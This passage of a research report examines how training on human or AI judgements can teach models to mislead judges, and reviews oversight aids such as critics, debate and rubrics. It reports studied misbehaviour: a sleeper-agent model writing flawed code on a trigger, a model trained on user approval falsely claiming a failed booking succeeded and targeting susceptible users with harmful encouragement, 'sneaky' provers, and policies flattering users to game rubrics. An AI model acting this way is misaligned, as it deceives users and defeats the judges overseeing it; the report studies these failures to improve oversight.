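The researchers then tried to find wrong programs without judges, using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with the two simplest tests, even the best of many versions of the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned separate ways of writing good and bad code, whereas a small model that fails a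 hard problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that detect deliberately trained misbehaviour may not detect errors that arise in ordinary training.

### What the reward models could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a problem in the experiment's code, found during an attempt to build on the experiment. During training, neither reward model for the questions was given the story that the questions were about, so both could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct.

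The policy received little more, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that they didn't for 86–88% of the questions. A policy that lacks this information can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to argue more convincingly.

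With the original setup, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the reported pattern for the general reward model, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, with the letter being A or B depending on the run. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although accuracy no longer fell.

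Wen and colleagues defended leaving the passage out of the reward model's inputs as part of the design, since real judges in a hurry can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper never mentions the omission. An appendix does list the inputs without the passage, but it doesn't comment on the omission, and the paper presents its method as a standard form of RLHF. The defence has some merit, because judges often lack information. The experiment shows what happens when the reward can't depend on the evidence, as with agents judged only by their own reports. But it is poor evidence of how much RLHF misleads judges when the reward model has access to the evidence.

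However, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and had no human judges. Their re-analysis therefore leaves open the main question of whether the remaining wrong answers of their more accurate model would have fooled people more often.

The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. More fundamentally, its reward never came from human judgements. The policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests, so it is useful but not very surprising to find that it learned to write programs that pass other people's simple tests.

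*The Policy Cliff* treats the original result as a real-world demonstration of its theory, which is more than the experiment can support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides indirect support for the original result by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Approval and misleading language rose together, but these figures don't show how often anyone believed something false.

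### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish hired judges from users, whose feedback has already caused the problem in commercial systems. Carroll had earlier worked on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

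In one setting, a user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when the user wanted that encouragement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

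In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users were susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

An average over all users would hide this behaviour. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 0% to 90% for 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points, and a random sample of 250 conversations includes about five with those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the one before training. Developers therefore need to test the model's answers to susceptible users separately, with requests like those used in training, because the cues the model has learned may not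 appear elsewhere.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

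No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers chose settings where they expected to find problems. They argue that the simulations need to be realistic only for a small minority of users, which is plausible for flattery and bad advice. Hired judges are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will assess its answer, but it can still learn tactics that work on judges in general.

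### How persuasive recent models are

The models in both 2024 experiments were small and are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the human before-and-after test on a model from 2025 or 2026. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well recent models change people's minds. Its four experiments, with 6,923 participants, compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders.

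Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. In a separate experiment with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

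Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had trained against them fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

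These results suggest one way training could mislead hurried judges. If a model learns to pack more claims into an answer, each claim gets less scrutiny. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation, the typical length, leave about 23 seconds for each. But the results don't show that training on approval made the models persuasive, because the researchers told the models to persuade and didn't compare versions from before and after training. The participants were also giving opinions on policies rather than judging whether answers were correct.

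When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. That eases the concern about lasting changes of opinion, but it doesn't help with training data, because a judge's first impression is recorded as the final judgment.

### Running the check

Developers can run this before-and-after check on their own models as follows.

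1. Choose questions at random from the kind of work the policy is trained on, and collect an answer to each from both versions.
2. Obtain a reference label for every answer, in the same way as when testing judges.
3. Give the answers to judges under their usual conditions. Don't reveal which version wrote an answer, and don't let anyone judge the same question twice.
4. Record each verdict, the judge's confidence and reasons, the time spent and any checks made, such as tests run or sources opened.
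5. Compare correctness and approval on all the questions, and the false positive rate on the questions that both versions got wrong.

The last step compares only questions that both versions get wrong, because otherwise the false positive rate can rise without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose the untrained version gets 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones wrong, and judges accept 20% of the wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones. Its false positive rate is 36%. If training corrects all the easy answers and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%. On the 40 questions that both versions get wrong, the rate is 60% before and after training.

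Let n be the number of shared errors, b the number where judges accept only the trained version's answer, and c the number where they accept only the untrained version's. Then

change in false positive rate = (b − c) / n,

with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n.

With n = 100, b = 35 and c = 11, the rate has risen by 24 points, give or take 12. The formula treats the verdicts as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when they come from only a few judges. Developers should also look at each judge's change separately, as Wen and colleagues did.

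The more training improves accuracy, the more questions the check needs. If accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as it did for Chandna and colleagues, the two versions share errors on at most 28% of questions, and on about 14% if their errors are unrelated. Finding 100 shared errors would then take about 360 to 700 questions.

A higher false positive rate also has to be weighed against any gain in accuracy. Suppose judges accept 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, but wrong answers become rare enough that the ones judges accept fall from 21% to 18% of all answers. Users would see slightly fewer convincing errors, but judges would be less likely to catch any given error. This lower chance of catching an error matters most where accepting a single one can do serious harm.

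If the rate has risen, developers should first check what the policy and the reward model could see during training, since a truncated document can cause the problem by itself. They can then shorten both versions' answers to the same length, without changing the conclusions, and have new judges assess them. If most of the rise disappears, length probably caused it. Where correctness can be scored automatically, developers can also train a third version on correctness to see how much of the rise comes from the reward.

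The human study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of judging, which is little compared with the time needed to collect tens of thousands of comparisons. The study took less work partly because both tasks already had reference labels.

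## Helping people judge outputs they could not judge alone

When a check of this kind shows that judges accept too many wrong outputs, developers can help the judges instead of replacing them. Most ways of helping assume that people can judge the help more easily than the output, an assumption that *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly. For example, a programmer who would have missed a bug can often confirm it in a minute once someone points to the line. But the help usually comes from an AI system, which may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the output.

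### Critics that point out flaws

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating critiques written by people. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game. Judges who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than judges who worked alone.

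Assisted judges took about as many flaws directly from the model's critiques as unassisted judges found in total. They added only about half that many of their own, perhaps because the critiques already covered the obvious ones or because the judges looked less hard once they had a list.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. Increasing model size improved the critiques more than it improved the summaries. However, the paper found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model that can tell an answer is bad but can't explain why is little help to a human judge, who has no specific flaw to check.

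McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to programs that ChatGPT had written for real requests. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, using contractors' choices of the better critique of a program. A contractor who can't find the bug may choose a critique that merely sounds expert, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs first. The contractors then knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. On programs without a planted bug, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the critics trained on their choices were worse.

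CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

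The critic also invents bugs. Longer critiques catch more real problems and contain more false ones, and the researchers could adjust the balance by generating many critiques of a program and keeping the one with the highest value of

r + c × n,

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it highlights and c sets how strongly to favour longer critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes this as a trade-off that the developers can configure.

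People help CriticGPT most by reducing the number of bugs it invents. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were also more complete than those of people working alone. AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024) reports that assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

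How much it helps to have a judge delete a critic's false flags depends on how common real bugs are. Suppose 20 programs in 100 have a serious bug. A critic flags 16 of them but also invents a serious bug in 24 of the 80 sound programs, so 24 of its 40 flags are wrong. If a judge checks every flag, keeps all the real ones and dismisses three quarters of the invented ones, 22 flags remain and 16 of them are right. The judge has found no new bugs, but the resulting comparisons penalize only 6 sound programs, instead of the 24 they would penalize if the judge trusted every flag.

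### Breaking the work into parts

A critic helps less when the judge can't read the whole output or the material behind it. To compare two summaries of a novel, a judge must first read the novel, which takes hours. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by having a model summarise short sections of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each step, the judge compared summaries of a text short enough to read. The finished summaries were often sensible, but few were as good as human-written ones.

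Errors can build up over successive steps and across sections. If each step has a 5% chance of losing an important fact, the fact has an 81% chance of surviving four steps. If each section summary has a 2% chance of containing a false statement added by the model, a book with 100 sections has an 87% chance of at least one such summary. Judges can catch some of these errors because each is visible to someone who reads the section alongside its summary.

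Other faults aren't visible in any one part. A will mentioned in chapter 2 of a novel may look trivial until it explains a murder in chapter 30. A model may reasonably leave the will out of its summary of chapter 2, and a judge who has read only that chapter will see no mistake, but the final summary will then fail to explain the murder. Similarly, two software components may each work as described but assume different units for a measurement.

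In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants then help people judge a harder task, and the system trained on those judgements can help them judge a still harder one. For example, people could train one assistant to find the relevant files in a large program and another to write tests. With help from both, they might be able to judge a system that redesigns the program.

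Each new system learns from judgements made with the help of earlier assistants. Suppose each generation of assistants causes judges to miss 10% of the kinds of fault they could still detect with the previous generation. After four generations, judges would detect only 66% of the original kinds. New tests against reference labels would reveal this decline as long as experts can supply the labels, but the method is meant for tasks where they can't.

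These figures assume that the losses are independent, but copies of one model are likely to make correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain more correlated errors than human research because of shared weights, training data and training processes. They argue that recursive reward modelling and debate may fail on such research because neither has a good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

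### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so it gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge only has to work through the points on which the debaters disagree, not the whole question.

Debate could save a judge a lot of work, as a board game shows. With 30 legal moves per turn and 10 turns left, the game can continue in about 590 trillion ways. Working out which side should win could mean searching a large share of them. But if two perfect players play it out, a judge who knows only the rules can watch that single game and see who wins. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that, under optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing time answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class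 of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes, and it includes many whose answers nobody knows how to check quickly.

Arguments in ordinary language have no such rules. A debater can spread a flaw across a long argument so that the opponent suspects it but can't locate it. Judges also make mistakes, and theoretical work cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows that systematic mistakes could let a dishonest debater win.

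Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested whether judges do better with a debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

| Study | Judges | What the debaters knew that the judges didn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | The text of a story | 84% correct with debate, 74% with an adviser |
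| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and weaker models | The text of a story | With debate, people 88% and models 76% correct; without help, 60% and 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Weaker models | The text in some tasks, nothing in others | Debate beat an adviser, but it didn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge had the same information |

Much of the gain comes from hiding the story from the judge. Without it, the judge can do little better than guess, and every accurate quotation from a debater supplies evidence. Suppose three passages support the right answer and one seems to support the wrong one. An adviser assigned to the wrong answer will quote only that one, while an opponent would quote the other three. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors with a single adviser in 2023 happened because the adviser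 obscured the relevant evidence.

If the judge has already read the text, a debater can contribute only reasoning. This helps when the debater sees an error that the judge missed but can recognise once the debater points it out. When the debaters understand the question no better than the judge, the judge gets two confident arguments and no new evidence. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

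Judging an agent by its final report is much like judging a story without reading it, as people did in the debate experiments with hidden stories. A second system with access to the agent's full record could quote the parts that show a skipped test or a failed booking. The evidence for debate is therefore stronger when judges lack access to the work than when they lack the ability to follow it. The experiments automatically checked that quotations were genuine, and a developer would need to do the same with quotations from an agent's record.

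It is also easy to beat an adviser who is wrong half the time. Always trusting that adviser gives 50% accuracy, while always trusting a model that chooses its own answers gives the model's own accuracy, which might be 75%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published test in which an aid for human judges had beaten this stronger baseline with a modern frontier model as the adviser. With AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate over an adviser that chose its own answer, although debate did help when the adviser was wrong.

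### A human debate experiment from 2026

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human participants, a more recent model (Claude Opus 4.5), and no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people across five conditions, and roughly half the people in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

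Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser they could question, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group had only about 90 people, so its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and may have been no better than a coin toss. This group also started with lower accuracy than the adviser group.

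Some ways of using the judgements worked better. When the researchers combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

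A developer could keep only the confident judgements. That would suit a project with plenty of outputs to compare, but it would leave the reward model with the least information about the questions that judges find hardest. Confidence might also become a less reliable sign that a judgement is correct once training favours debaters who make judges confident.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

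The simplest aid is a conversation with the model. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question a chatbot did better on exam questions and questions about long passages than people without the chatbot or the chatbot alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggests that people can learn to get reliable answers from an unreliable system.

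Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success may come from a simple strategy in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. Together they get 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. If the model's 70% instead includes every question the person can answer, it is right on only half of the others, and together they get 70%, the same as the model alone. As models learn more of what people know, the benefit disappears, even though people are no worse at judging than before.

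Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. In one, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

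The other study gave people more time and access to the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

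Research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted every true detail in it as support for the conclusion because they had seen the answer first. Ten other people did the same research without an AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer, though two others did worse than almost everybody. Ten people are too few to show that working without the model is better, but the result is a good reason for any test of an aid to include a group that works without it.

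### When the pair does worse than its better half

The results for Recchia and colleagues' participants fit a wider pattern, which they document by citing a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In those experiments, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do worse than their better member when making decisions and better when creating content. They usually beat both members when the person was the better one, and did worse than the AI system when it was better. In the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, the review found no clear gain or loss.

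AI systems increasingly judge outputs better than people do. One response is to give people only the cases they still judge better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did this for fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Its AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. The checker's verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched that verdict.

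The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy: showing people the checker's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right. When the checker was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not make them less accurate. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the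 checker was right but significantly lowered it when the checker was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Presenting two such explanations as a one-round debate neither helped nor hurt the judges. This fits the pattern in the earlier debate experiments, because these judges could search the web and so had access to the same information.

With evidence available and several people voting on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7%, and the combined system with unaided people reached 90.3%. Showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgments worse. An aid that helps new judges may therefore need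 to be tested again after a few months.

Dividing the work by confidence also limits overall accuracy. The checker was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so no person would see its other 125 or so mistakes. Even perfect judgement on the remaining 280 sentences would raise overall accuracy only to 93.5%. In training, a policy could exploit this by writing false sentences that the checker confidently accepts. Developers can reduce the risk by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases.

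### Outputs made to mislead

Most of these experiments used ordinary mistakes. It is harder to help judges catch the errors of a system trained on their approval, because training reinforces the errors they miss.

Saunders and colleagues came closer to this by using summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Assisted judges found the intended flaw 50% more often than unassisted ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that a critic would miss in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. People created the difficult examples in both studies, but a policy in training can try far more variations than a person can, and it gets feedback on each.

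Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasion by selecting the most persuasive arguments. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate, because judges agreed with the advisers more often whether they were right or wrong. This is the best evidence that debate can withstand some optimisation pressure. However, the two debaters were equally persuasive, and selecting among finished arguments applies less pressure than training a model to produce them.

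In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI changed how the system writes its solutions rather than what the judge sees. Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its reasoning hard to follow, as the judges of Wen and colleagues' more accurate models found. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model, the *verifier*, could check. They repeated these steps:

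1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data.

The sneaky prover supplies the convincing errors that ordinary training data lacks, so the verifier learns to catch them. As training went on, people with little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although it had not been trained on their judgements, and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore makes an honest system easier to check, but it also shows how to build a system that is harder to check. It needs known answers to decide which solutions are correct, and making solutions clearer reduced accuracy somewhat.

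None of these experiments trained a policy on the approval of people who were using the aid and then measured how many wrong outputs those people accepted. Suppose judges accept 40% of wrong outputs alone and 20% with a critic. If developers train a policy on the choices judges make with the critic, it will learn to produce errors that both the judges and the critic miss. The rate with the critic might settle at 25%, which would keep most of the benefit, or climb to 40%. Developers could find out by running the before-and-after check with the aid and having a separate group judge the same outputs without it.

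### Use in training released models

The human experiments have had little visible effect on how companies train their models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report no documented case of a frontier laboratory using methods like these in production. The closest candidate is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues ran on ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated "flawless". It found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build similar critics into its labelling process, but this doesn't show that any released model learned from judgements made with a critic's help. Companies publish few details of their training, so they may use such aids without saying so.

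The time reviews take may be one reason for the slow uptake. Contractors took 50 minutes to review a program, and at that rate 50,000 reviews would take more than 41,000 hours. OpenAI also says that it trained CriticGPT on quite short answers, and that supervising agents will require methods that help people understand long and complex tasks.

Researchers have begun to use debate in training, but with AI models as the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to produce rewards rather than to help people find answers. Carro and colleagues cite two more experiments from 2026. In one, training with debate led to fewer attempts to game the reward than ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. In the other, training with debate improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

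## Replacing the human judgement with other signals

When an AI judge picks the winner of a debate, no person assesses the output. Developers can also train a policy by running a program that checks the result, giving an AI judge criteria to apply, or using what a model has already learned, instead of asking people to compare outputs. People still write the tests, choose the criteria and decide what the model should identify, so human mistakes can enter at those points instead.

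### Checking results automatically

If a task has a checkable result, a program can replace the reward model. The policy attempts the same problem several times, the program gives 1 to attempts that pass and 0 to the rest, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. The program may compare the output with a known answer, run unit tests (short programs that try the code on chosen inputs) or verify a formal proof. A confident tone doesn't affect the score, and the program can grade millions of attempts.

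A check against a known answer can still reward bad reasoning. Many training methods compare each attempt with the others at the same problem, using

A = (R − μ) / s,

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy guesses eight times at a question with four options. It has a 90% chance of being right at least once. If exactly one guess is right, that attempt gets A = 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4, so training strongly reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

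Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextRL* that right answers with faulty reasoning were common when they trained a model on questions about images. They gave the checker a full worked solution instead of just the final answer, which made its verdicts more accurate. But the same AI model generated the worked solutions, picked the best one and acted as the checker, so an error it can't recognise could pass through all three steps.

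False acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a set of tests accepts 5% of wrong programs. If the policy solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, about 10% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it solves the problem in only 1% of its attempts, 83% of those that pass are wrong, and training mostly teaches the policy to write wrong programs that pass the tests.

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI paid developers to screen the problems for unfair tests before releasing the set in 2024. In February 2026, it audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%, or about 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions, which the earlier screening had missed. The audit covered only problems that models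 often failed, so it provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong programs, which would be more common among the problems that models seemed to solve.

### What a formal proof settles

Once a computer has checked a formal proof, people still have to decide whether its statement is the theorem they wanted, which can be hard. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can mean something slightly different in Lean. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is also easy to prove, but the result is uninformative.

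OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model generated the arguments, while people helped formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed.

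Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. SiliconANGLE reports that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing the problems, replied that the model had found solutions that others had already published.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. If a mathematician needed one day to confirm that a formal statement matched its problem, checking 722 statements would take about three working years. The manuscripts without formal proofs need more work, because someone has to check the reasoning too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of research-level problems, acknowledges that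 correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

A developer who rewards the policy for every proof that Lean accepts needs people to check the theorem statements before training starts. If the policy is allowed to write its own statements, it can earn the reward by proving something easier.

### Rubrics that an AI judge applies

No program can check most medical advice, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is such a list, with points for each criterion. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is

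score = points earned / most points available.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for suggesting they wait until morning. An answer that only recommends the ambulance scores 10 / 15, or 0.67. One that asks when the pain began and then suggests waiting scores (5 − 8) / 15, or −0.2. Unlike a comparison, the rubric can record that one fault is much more serious than another.

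HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much expert work this can take. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as the judge on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The model's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians' matched each other's. This is good evidence that an AI judge can apply a criterion, but not that the criteria or their weights are right.

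HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use rubric scores as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The model scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than when they trained it on an AI judge's single overall mark. AI models wrote the training rubrics using reference answers, so experts contributed less than they did to HealthBench. The final test also used rubrics and an AI judge, so the model may have improved partly because it was trained to satisfy that kind of evaluation.

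Policies also learn to exploit rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes a policy that began its answers by complimenting the user's question and ended them by praising its own work. The researchers had to add a rubric that penalised both behaviours. A simpler exploit is to include everything. If a rubric gives points for mentioning the correct diagnosis and doesn't penalise wrong ones, an answer that lists twenty possible diagnoses will usually earn the points.

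Experts can reduce this problem by reading the highest-scoring answers during training and adding criteria for the faults they find. Their judgement then affects thousands of later verdicts, which makes good use of their time but also spreads any mistake in a criterion.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

Writing a rubric for every request is expensive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead used a short list of general principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Their procedure had four steps:

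1. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a principle and rewrites them. The researchers train it on the rewritten answers.
2. The trained model produces two answers to each of a set of requests.
3. An AI judge reads both answers alongside one of the principles, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each answer being better.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to these probabilities and train the policy against it.

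In the third step, if the AI judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the label is a 75% preference for A. Bai and colleagues used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, which the AI judge interpreted in each case.

AI judges learn from human writing, and usually from human feedback too, so they may repeat people's mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a sign of this in Llama models trained to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Models trained on GPT-4o's choices agreed with the majority of four people 65.2% of the time, and models trained on human choices did so 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that the human feedback in GPT-4o's training may limit how well it judges helpfulness.

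AI systems can also agree with each other and disagree with people. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo's choices on pairs from HH-RLHF with those of two versions of a public reward model, one from before it was trained on HH-RLHF and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model also agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed.

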